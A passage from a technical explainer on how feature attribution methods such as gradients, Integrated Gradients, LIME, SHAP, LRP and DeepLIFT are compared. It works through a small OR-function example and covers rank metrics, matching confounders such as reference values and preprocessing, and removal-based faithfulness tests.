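# How Feature Attribution Methods Are Compared: Metrics, Faithfulness Tests and Selection Bias

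## What is a feature attribution method, and why do different methods give different answers?

A feature attribution method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input, and gives each part of that input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. The parts are called *features*, and they can be the pixels of an image, the words of a review, or the columns of a loan application. The number is the feature's *attribution*, and a method that produces attributions is also called an *explainer*.

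People mostly use attributions to check what a model relies on. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained a text classifier that told messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either. Another possible use is in lending. US lenders must by law state their principal reasons for turning down an applicant, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss proposals to use explainers to identify those reasons. Both uses are harder because two explainers often give the features different scores for the same prediction.

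### The explained score and the attribution vector

An input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ has $d$ features. A classifier usually produces one number per class, but an explainer can only account for one number at a time, so the user first picks an *explained score* $f(x)$. This is typically the probability of the predicted class or its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The class then stays fixed. If the model labels a photo "cat", the explained score remains the cat score even on altered copies that the model would label "dog". The explainer returns an attribution vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, with one signed number per feature.

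Most explainers also need a *reference value* for each feature, something that stands for the feature being absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, build this into their definition, on the grounds that people who blame a cause implicitly compare with a situation where the cause is missing. For images they use a black picture. Given a full reference input $x'$, many explainers aim for attributions that add up to the change in score:

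$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property goes by the name of *completeness*. It fixes the total and leaves the split open.

A two-feature function is enough to show how differently explainers can split it:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1),$$

where $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0,z)$, the standard nonlinearity in neural networks. On inputs of 0 and 1 this is a logical OR: the score is 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at the other three corners. Take $(1,1)$ as the input to explain and $(0,0)$ as the reference. The score has gone up by 1, and either feature could have done that alone.

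### Gradient methods

The plain gradient, $\phi_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$, is the slope of the score being explained with respect to feature $i$, with all other features held fixed. At $(1,1)$ both relu terms are active and their slopes of 1 cancel, so each feature gets an attribution of 0.

Gradient times input, $\phi_i = x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, estimates a feature's contribution by multiplying its value by the slope. The idea comes from linear models, where $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ and the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what the feature adds. For a curved function, the products sum to a first-order estimate of $f(x) - f(0)$, so the method implicitly uses zero as the reference value. For the OR function, it gives each feature $1 \times 0 = 0$.

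An attribution of zero seems odd for two features that together raised the score from 0 to 1. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a nearly identical network to illustrate the cause, which they call saturation. Past a certain point, increasing the input no longer changes the output, so the local slope is zero however much the inputs contributed to the output.

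Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by adding up slopes along the whole straight line from the reference to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

By the chain rule, the sum over features of $(x_i - x_i')$ times the slope is the rate at which $f$ changes along the line. Integrating that rate over the whole line gives $f(x) - f(x')$, which proves completeness. For the OR function, the line runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. Each feature's slope is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$, where $x_1 + x_2$ reaches 1, and 0 after that. Integrating the slope gives each feature an attribution of 0.5.

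In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in score, and taking more steps if they don't.

### Perturbation methods

These methods change the input, run the model again and compare the scores. They don't need gradients, so they work even when only the model's outputs are available.

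Occlusion replaces one feature (or one patch of an image) with its reference value and records the drop:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x_i').$$

In the OR example, switching off $x_1$ leaves $(0,1)$, which still scores 1, so the drop is 0. The same is true of $x_2$. Occlusion misses features when either one alone is enough to produce the score, and it overcounts them when the score depends on having both. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, removing either feature reduces the score from 1 to 0, so each gets 1 and the attributions sum to twice the change from removing both.

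LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of the input. It draws many copies of the input with random subsets of features switched off, scores each copy with the model, and weights it by closeness to the original. It then fits a linear function $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, so as to minimise

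$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

with a cap on how many features may have non-zero weight. Here $f(z)$ is the score of the masked copy, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide "nearby" is. The fitted weights are the attributions.

The kernel width $\sigma$ affects LIME's weights considerably. Fitting LIME to all four on/off combinations of the OR example, with ordinary Euclidean distance and no cap, gives each feature a weight of $1/(1 + e^{1/\sigma^2})$. This weight is 0.02 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.27 for $\sigma = 1$, and it approaches 0.5 as $\sigma$ grows. LIME therefore nearly agrees with occlusion when the kernel is narrow and with Integrated Gradients when it is wide.

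Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of what it adds to every set of the other features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The weights are what one gets by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging. With two features there are two orders. When $x_1$ goes first it lifts the OR score from 0 to 1, and when it goes second it adds nothing, so it gets 0.5, as does $x_2$.

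Several methods already explained model predictions with Shapley values when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought them together with LIME and other explainers in one framework, which they named SHAP. They take $v(S)$ to be the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. They also prove a uniqueness result for explainers that describe the model with a linear function of on/off variables, as LIME does. Only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once:

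- the attributions add up to the prediction, counting a constant term;
- a feature that is missing from the input gets 0;
- if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, its attribution does not fall.

The theorem holds only after someone has defined what "absent" means for a feature, and that choice changes the attribution scores. The theorem therefore doesn't settle which explainer is right, though people quote it as if it did.

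Exact Shapley values need on the order of $2^d$ model evaluations, hopeless for an image. The approximation Kernel SHAP turns out to be LIME's regression with a different weighting. A mask with $|z|$ features switched on gets weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

with no cap on the number of features. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, which forces the linear fit to match the model exactly at both. For the OR function, that constraint makes the two attributions sum to 1, and the regression splits them evenly.

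### Rule-based methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes the score back through the network, layer by layer, according to fixed rules. "Rule-based" refers to these propagation rules, not to the if-then rules that explainers such as Anchors produce ("if these words are present, the model almost always predicts positive"). Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that Anchors gives no number per feature.

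LRP first runs the model forward and stores the activation $a_j$ of every neuron. It then sets the relevance of the output to $f(x)$. Going backward, each neuron $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ to the neurons $j$ below it, in proportion to what each one fed in:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{b_k + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k.$$

Here $w_{jk}$ is the weight of the connection and $b_k$ is the neuron's bias, a constant it adds regardless of the input. The relevance that reaches the input layer is the attribution. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare the scheme to current in an electrical circuit, where whatever flows in must flow out. Relevance is conserved like this only in a network without biases, because a bias in the denominator absorbs some of the relevance, which is then not attributed to any feature.

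The OR example shows how much of a network's output can be attributed to a bias. The network has two hidden neurons. When both inputs are 1, $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) = 2$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1) = 1$, so the output is $h_1 - h_2 = 1$.

1. The output's relevance is 1. Neuron $h_1$ supplied $+2$ and $h_2$ supplied $-1$ of that total, so they receive relevance 2 and $-1$.
2. Neuron $h_1$ got 1 from each feature and passes each of them $+1$.
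3. Neuron $h_2$ got 1 from each feature and $-1$ from its bias, for a total of 1. It passes $-1$ to each feature and $+1$ to the bias.

Each feature ends with $1 - 1 = 0$, and the entire score goes to the bias. Gradient times input gives the same answer because, as the earlier paper *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows, LRP reduces to gradient times input when all activations are piecewise linear, as relu is.

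Practitioners therefore also use other rules. One common variant, the $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rule, counts only positive contributions, so $h_2$, which pulled the score down, receives nothing. All the relevance goes to $h_1$, which splits it into 0.5 and 0.5.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backward, but it propagates differences from a reference input. It runs the network on both inputs and gives each nonlinearity a multiplier equal to its change in output divided by its change in input. In the OR example, $h_1$ goes from 0 to 2 as its input goes from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. Neuron $h_2$ goes from 0 to 1 as its input goes from $-1$ to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. Each feature gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

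These methods need access to the network's internals, but they are fast. On VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the time, Samek and colleagues measured 204 explanations per second for LRP, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients and 2.4 for occlusion.

### Why no method has made an error

All of these numbers describe one function at one point, and every calculation is right. They differ because they are answers to different questions.

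| Explainer | Attribution to each feature | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | How fast does the score move if this feature changes very slightly? |
| Gradient times input | 0 | What did the feature add, if the slope here held all the way back to zero? |
| Occlusion | 0 | How far does the score fall if this feature alone goes? |
| LIME | 0 to 0.5, by kernel width | What weight does the feature get in the best linear fit nearby? |
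| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | How much of the rise comes through this feature as all features grow together from the reference? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | What does the feature add on average, over all orders of adding features? |
| LRP, plain rule | 0 (bias: 1) | What share of the score flows back to the feature once biases take theirs? |
| LRP, positive only | 0.5 | What share of the supporting evidence flows back to the feature? |
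| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | What share of the change from the reference flows back to the feature? |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on OR, but they answer different questions and can disagree on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with reference $(0,0)$. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from the reference to the input, while Shapley values give each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

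Rule-based methods can also give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. For example, $\mathrm{relu}(1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - x_1 - x_2))$ equals the OR function above for every input. When positive-only LRP is run on it at $(1,1)$, the inner neuron is off, so the outer neuron's bias receives all the relevance and each feature gets 0 instead of the 0.5 it got with the first wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues use the term implementation invariance for the property of not depending on the wiring in this way. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that have this property and DeepLIFT and LRP among those that don't.

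Sarpong and Commey's table, however, lists both DeepLIFT's multiplier rule and the standard LRP rules as invariant. That is fair for plain LRP on relu networks, where it reduces to gradient times input, but wrong for DeepLIFT. The Integrated Gradients paper gives two equivalent networks, $\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{relu}(x_2))$ and $\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2))$. At $(3,1)$ with reference $(0,0)$, the multiplier rule gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ on the first and $(2, -1)$ on the second. This difference is a defect for someone who cares only about what function the model computes, but may not be for someone auditing its internals.

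The same split appears in trained networks. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three coupled equations that meteorologists use as a model of chaos. Because the equations are known, the team could use the physics alone to calculate separate reference answers for plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The attribution methods fell into three groups: the plain gradient by itself, gradient times input with LRP, and Integrated Gradients with Shapley values. Signed attributions from the first group were nearly uncorrelated with those from the second ($-0.08$ to 0.02).

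Excluding positive-only LRP, the size of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for the explainer's own group, and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched reference. These groups cut across the gradient, perturbation and rule-based families, so how an explainer computes its attributions is a poor guide to what they mean.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

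Even if explainers address different questions, we still want to know how well each addresses its own. This is usually called *faithfulness*, meaning how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on an input. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept confusing the two, and that doing so is dangerous. A judge who sees a defendant's risk score with a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

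They also describe an imaginary explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users quickly learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve. The tool is useful even though its highlights give no information about how the model decided.

The OR example invites a mild form of the same mistake. An even split looks sensible and a pair of zeros looks broken, but that reaction reflects the reader's expectations. Newer evidence suggests that plausibility and fidelity to the model also respond differently to training. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines methods that train a model partly on its own explanations, and finds that fidelity "does not increase as reliably as plausibility".

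People can label which words in a review ought to matter, but those labels record how a person would do the task, which may differ from how the model does it. Sundararajan and colleagues mention an image of a cabbage butterfly where the attributions also fall on the leaf beneath it. A score based on a box drawn around the butterfly would count that as a mistake, though the model may well have used the leaf. To label what the model used, annotators would already have to know how it decides, and then, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, nobody would need the explainer. Samek and colleagues reach the same conclusion for deep networks. Except in test cases where researchers plant the answer themselves, evaluation therefore relies on indirect evidence, most often from removing features and measuring how the model's score changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*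 (2026), a thesis on language models, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem for this reason.

Missing information explains only part of the disagreement. The OR function is fully known, and its attributions are still disputed. Shanklin and colleagues give what seems the best explanation, which is that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An attribution is supposed to represent the model accurately, but that requirement leaves open what the number means. In the OR example, 0 is correct if the number means how much the score drops when that feature alone is removed, and 0.5 is correct if it means the feature's fair share of the total change. Every faithfulness test has to adopt one meaning, so tests that adopt different meanings can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

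Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful an explanation method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation that is simpler than the model loses information, so there will always be some input where it doesn't match the model.

### Rank correlation and top-k sets

Attributions from different explainers often come on different scales. A plain gradient is a slope, while an Integrated Gradients attribution is a piece of a score. Comparisons therefore tend to look only at the order in which each explainer puts the features, by signed value or by absolute size. A *rank correlation* condenses the similarity of two orders into a number from $-1$ (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Two versions are common. With no ties,

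$$\text{Spearman: } \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \text{Kendall: } \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. $C$ is the number of pairs of features that the two explainers rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders.

The *top-k set* of an explainer is the set of $k$ features with the largest attributions. We can compare two explainers by the fraction of features their top-k sets share. For two random rankings of $d$ features, this fraction averages $k/d$, which is high when there are few features. With three inputs, as in the Lorenz network, a random guess at the most important one is right a third of the time.

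Rank correlation and agreement on the top features can favor different explainers. Suppose explainer A ranks five features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, explainer B ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, and explainer C ranks them 1, 2, 5, 4, 3. B is closer to A than C is by both Spearman's formula (0.8 against 0.6) and Kendall's (0.6 against 0.4). But B has a different top feature, while C matches A on the first two places and differs only at the bottom of the list, where attributions are often tiny. A user who reads only the top two reasons should prefer C as a substitute for A.

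Both measures also ignore the size of the attributions, which is sometimes all that differs between explainers. In the OR example, each explainer gives the two features equal scores, so the rank correlation is undefined and the top-1 set is arbitrary. Neither measure detects that one group of explainers gave the features all of the credit and another gave them none.

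## What must be held equal before two methods can be compared?

Two explainers can disagree simply because they are set up differently. Even a single explainer, Integrated Gradients, can give different attributions for the same model and input when only the reference changes. For the product $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, a reference of $(0,0)$ gives 0.5 to each feature. A reference of $(1,0)$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ changes between the reference and the input.

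Sarpong and Commey use this example to argue that, in general, a disagreement between explainers is informative about the model only to the extent that the explainers share a definition of absence, a reference, a path from reference to input, and a way of perturbing the input. To the extent that these choices differ, the disagreement reflects them instead of the model.

Taken literally, the principle would rule out most comparisons. Integrated Gradients moves all features together and Shapley values add them one at a time, so if they had to share a path they would hardly be two explainers. It seems more useful to match the settings that a user can change freely, and to treat the rest as the thing under comparison. Sarpong and Commey's protocol for investigating a disagreement comes close to this, since the path is not on its list:

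1. Check that both explainers use the same explained score and the same features.
2. Compare their definitions of absence and their references.
3. Measure each explainer's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in steps 1 to 3 matches.

The protocol doesn't mention signs or data preprocessing, which can also produce a spurious disagreement.

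### The explained score

Suppose a classifier computes a cat logit $3x_1 + x_2$ and a dog logit $3x_1 - x_2$. The gradient of the cat logit is $(3, 1)$, which makes $x_1$ the top feature. But $x_1$ raises both logits equally, so it cancels out of the probabilities. At $(1,1)$ the gradient of the cat probability is $(0, 0.21)$, so only $x_2$ affects it.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) explains that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two models can give identical probabilities around an input and have very different logit gradients. Attributions computed from logits and from probabilities are both legitimate, because $x_1$ adds evidence for "cat" but not for "cat rather than dog".

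This mismatch is easy to create by accident. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) point out that most attribution methods for neural networks skip the final step that computes probabilities. A black-box explainer such as LIME often has access only to the probabilities.

### What counts as a feature

Gradient methods score each pixel separately. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP usually score superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels that all get the same score. Sharing a score helps them in the pointing game, a test that counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for first place is on the object. If the top superpixel has 1,000 pixels and only 10 are on the object, it still counts as a hit,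 even though a pixel drawn at random from it would hit 1% of the time. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) calculates the hit rate for such a random draw instead, most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP disappears.

Adding up the scores of small features doesn't always give the score of the larger feature they form. For the OR function at $(1,1)$, occluding either feature alone gives 0, so the scores sum to 0, but occluding both together gives 1. Similarly, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that perturbation methods were much more reliable on word-based tasks when they perturbed whole words than when they aggregated scores from smaller pieces.

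Using the same granularity for every method can still favour one of them. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces which earlier parts of a conversation a language model's output depends on, with either sentences or words as features. Averaged attention weights did better with sentences, probably because attention spikes on punctuation and function words, and averaging over a longer span smooths out the spikes. A rival method, AttnTrace, did better with words, and on one benchmark its recall of the true sources was 0.28 higher than with sentences. The main experiments used sentences for every method, partly because AttnTrace was impractical on words at scale. This choice is reasonable, but it puts AttnTrace at a disadvantage.

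In tabular data, the problem usually comes from categorical features. If each category has its own yes/no column, one fact can receive several attributions. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of separate columns for "smoker=yes" and "smoker=no". In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared KernelSHAP and LIME on a model that predicts income from 106 yes/no columns of census data. Patel had both explainers score the 12 original columns, because occupation alone would otherwise have received 15 attributions. The explainers also need the same candidate set, and whoever picks it can bias the result.

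### Signed or absolute attributions

Suppose an explainer gives three features attributions of 5, −4 and 1. Its top two features are the first and third if ranked by signed value, but the first and second if ranked by absolute value. The two sets share only one feature, even though they come from the same attributions. The choice of ranking also matters for tests where removing the top features is supposed to lower the score, since removing a feature with a negative attribution should raise it.

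The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. If a feature's slope is +1 on one copy and −1 on another, averaging first gives 0 and taking absolute values first gives 1. Sarpong and Commey note that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) lists the treatment of signs and the choice of output to explain as the two common confounders that a benchmark must hold constant before it ranks methods.

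### A linear model as a check on the code

On a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, explainers with matching settings, including the same reference $x'$, must return the same attributions.

For Integrated Gradients, the slope is $w_i$ everywhere on the line, so

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 w_i\, d\alpha = w_i(x_i - x_i').$$

Gradient times input gives the same product directly if "input" means the difference from the reference. The usual form, $w_i x_i$, takes the reference to be zero ($x' = 0$).

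Interventional SHAP fills in absent features from a set of reference rows, whatever the values of the features that are present. If feature $j$ averages $\mu_j$ over those rows, then

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \mu_j.$$

Adding feature $i$ to any set $S$ replaces $w_i\mu_i$ with $w_i x_i$, so it always contributes $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these identical contributions, so it also equals $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. All three explainers match if $x'$ is the average reference row.

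For example, let $f = 5 + 3x_1 - 2x_2$, with input $(4,1)$ and reference $(1,3)$. The attributions are 9 and 4, which sum to $15 - 2 = 13$, the change in score. If a program returns anything else, it may be using a default reference, explaining the wrong class or mixing up the columns.

The explainers agree in this check because the slopes are constant and the features don't interact, so every path and every order gives the same split. Passing it is therefore no evidence that they agree in general. The OR function has neither property, and explainers disagree on it even with the same reference.

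The word "interventional" is also essential, because two programs both called SHAP can disagree even on a linear model with one non-zero weight. Conditional SHAP fills in absent features with values that are likely given the ones present. Let $f = x_1$, and suppose $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, with mean 0. At $(1,1)$, interventional SHAP attributes 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, while conditional SHAP attributes 0.5 to each because $x_2$ carries the same information as $x_1$.

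### Reference values and preprocessing

Preprocessing can change the reference without anyone noticing. Suppose a linear model has a weight of 0.1 for age, the applicant is 40 and the average age is 38. On raw ages, gradient times input gives $0.1 \times 40 = 4$. Many pipelines first subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Zero then represents an age of 38, and the attribution falls to $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. Age may drop from the top of the feature ranking to the bottom, although the predictions are the same.

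Koenen and Wright compared explainers on simulated data in which 12 features each made a separate, known contribution to the outcome. They trained networks on the data, repeated each setting 200 times, and correlated each feature's attributions with its true contributions across 1,000 test cases. With centred data, most explainers agreed, except for plain gradients and a version of LRP that weights positive and negative relevance differently. Without centring, explainers with a zero reference became less accurate and less stable as the effects became less linear. Using the feature means as the reference largely fixed this for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

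Koenen and Wright conclude that explainers disagree mainly because they use different references, but the study's design favours that conclusion. Correlating one feature at a time ignores constant shifts, and in a linear model a new reference produces only a constant shift. The simulated features also never interact, so there is no joint effect to split, and splitting a joint effect caused the whole problem with OR.

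Another of their simulations shows that results depend heavily on the task. Only 10 of 20 features mattered, and the task was to rank those 10 highest. Plain gradients, which had done badly before, were nearly perfect for linear effects. Integrated Gradients with a mean reference was clearly weaker, presumably because a feature close to its mean gets an attribution close to zero however much the model relies on it. The choice of reference also changes how removal tests rank explainers.

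Patel tested another routine preprocessing step, sorting ages into bins. Patel kept the model fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin. With three equally wide bins, everyone under 41.3 was given an age of 29.2. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people, yet the typical change in KernelSHAP's age attribution was 59 times as large as the change from rerunning it with a new random seed. For LIME, the ratio was 3.2. The feature rankings barely changed, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979, so comparing only rankings would have missed the effect.

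KernelSHAP and LIME were not given the same problem here. Patel proves that for KernelSHAP, binning is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a binned age, against reference rows with binned ages. This equivalence fails for LIME, which still draws its perturbations from the raw ages. LIME's software also sorts continuous features into four bins by default, so Patel had to switch this off to keep the "unbinned" condition unbinned.

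### Propagation rules, sample counts and computing budget

An explainer's name often doesn't specify its settings, so a benchmark result for "LRP" means little unless the rule is reported. LRP's plain and positive-only rules disagreed on the OR function. In Koenen and Wright's simulations, the plain rule tracked linear effects well, while the rule that weights positive and negative relevance unequally was little better than guessing on non-linear effects.

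Integrated Gradients lets the user choose the number of steps, and this choice affects the result. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ with input 1 and reference 0, the exact attribution is 0.993. If the program uses the slope at the end of each step, it gives 0.03 with one step, 0.77 with ten and 0.985 with 300. The one-step version is gradient times input, so a benchmark that uses too few steps is partly testing a different method.

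Compute budgets are harder to match. In Patel's comparison, KernelSHAP evaluated 1,500 feature subsets on 40 reference rows each, or 60,000 model calls per explanation, while LIME made 5,000. Patel acknowledges that the two methods did not have equal compute budgets. LIME's age attribution, as a share of the total, varied 5.1 times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's. Sampling noise usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so twelve times as many calls might cut LIME's noise by a factor of about 3.5. The difference in compute could therefore explain much of the gap.

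Giving each explainer the same compute budget is right if the question is which one gives the best result within that budget. To compare what the explainers compute, it is better to run each one until its attributions stop changing.

### Testing attributions against every possible replacement

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much matching matters in a model small enough to test every feature directly. The model, flyvis, is a neural network that detects motion and is wired according to a map of the fruit fly's visual system. The features are 604 internal connections, each covering all contacts from one cell type to another. In ten trained copies of the network, Dhawan replaced the signal through each connection in turn and recorded the relative change in motion output for two moving patterns. The replacement was zero, the connection's average signal on other movies, or its signal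 on the other pattern.

Dhawan compared these measured effects with scores from Integrated Gradients and edge attribution patching, which uses a single gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a connection's signal. Both methods had a version for each kind of replacement. The table shows the results for replacing the signal with zero and with the average signal. AUROC is the probability that a connection from the true top 20 ranks above one from outside it, and guessing would score 0.5.

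| Explainer | Built for | Tested against | Rank correlation (pattern 1, pattern 2) | AUROC | True top 20 found in explainer's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | zero | zero | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.93 | 10.0 |
| Edge attribution patching | zero | average | 0.19, 0.06 | 0.93 | 9.7 |
| Edge attribution patching | average | average | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.97 | 13.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | zero | zero | 0.78, 0.61 | 0.94 | 9.5 |
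| Integrated Gradients | zero | average | 0.12, 0.01 | 0.92 | 8.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | average | average | 0.57, 0.39 | 0.95 | 10.1 |

The important connections ranked high under any reference, with an AUROC above 0.91, but the sizes of the attributions were meaningful only for the replacement they were built for. The mismatch also affected the ranking among important connections. For the 100 or so largest effects, matching the reference to the replacement raised the rank correlation for edge attribution patching from 0.13 to 0.78. Despite the high AUROC, even the best version still missed about 7 of the true top 20 connections.

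Edge attribution patching looks like the better explainer here, but the comparison isn't fully matched, because its formula estimates the effect of replacing one connection, which is what the test measures, while the matched version of Integrated Gradients changes all 604 connections together along its path. The results for the second pattern are also less reliable. In six of the ten networks, the second pattern's output was at most about 2% of the first's, and dividing by such a small number makes the effects unstable.

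A shared reference can still mislead if it contains information about the test input. Dhawan also replaced signals with their average on the test movie. With these replacements, a search for small sets of connections that could reproduce the behaviour on their own succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. In the other 13, the network got its information about the movie from the replacement signals.

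## How do tests based on removing or changing features work?

In the fly model, Dhawan could replace the signal through each connection in turn and measure the effect on the output. Testing every combination would be impossible because 604 connections have $2^{604}$ subsets, yet combinations matter when one feature can substitute for another. Most faithfulness tests therefore use the explanation to decide what to change. The tester alters the features an explainer ranks high or low, runs the model again and checks whether the score being explained changes as the explanation implies.

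Shanklin and colleagues put eight of these tests into one formal scheme and found that they reward three different things. Some reward finding features that the score depends on, some reward finding features that support the score by themselves, and some reward attributions that predict how much the score will change.

Let $S_k$ be an explainer's top-k set, $x^{\setminus S}$ the input with the features in $S$ removed, and $x^{S}$ the input with only those features kept. A small model shows how the tests come apart:

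$$f(x) = 0.6\,\mathrm{OR}(x_1,x_2) + 0.3\,x_3.$$

A film-review classifier might use three features, the words "superb", "wonderful" and "funny", each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed. Either "superb" or "wonderful" adds 0.6 to the score, but having both adds no more than having one. "Funny" adds another 0.3, so a review with all three words scores 0.9.

### Removing the top features

The simplest test removes the whole top-k set at once. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, call the resulting drop *comprehensiveness*:

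$$\mathrm{comp}(k) = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S_k}).$$

A large drop means that the model depended on those features, and a negative value means that it became more confident without them. At $k=1$, an explainer that ranks $x_3$ first scores 0.3, while one that ranks $x_1$ first scores 0 because $x_2$ keeps the OR at 1.

A single $k$ tests only one cut through the ranking. For images, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already proposed removing features one after another, most relevant first (MoRF), and averaging the drops over $L$ steps:

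$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S_k})\big].$$

AOPC stands for *area over the perturbation curve*. The curve plots the score against the number of features removed, so a steep early fall leaves a large area above it. They used squares of 9 by 9 pixels as features and removed them by overwriting them with random values. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and averaged over 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP had the largest area on all three, ahead of gradients and an older backward method, deconvolution. On one dataset, removing squares in the order given by the gradient heatmaps produced a smaller area than removing them in random order.

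*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses nearly the same test, the *deletion curve*, but measures the area under the curve, so smaller is better. When both tests use the same steps and the same replacement, the average score and the average drop always add up to $f(x)$, so the two measures rank explainers identically.

The *prediction gap on important features* (PGI), from the benchmark *OpenXAI* (2022), measures how much the prediction changes when the top features are perturbed. For continuous features, the usual perturbation is random noise:

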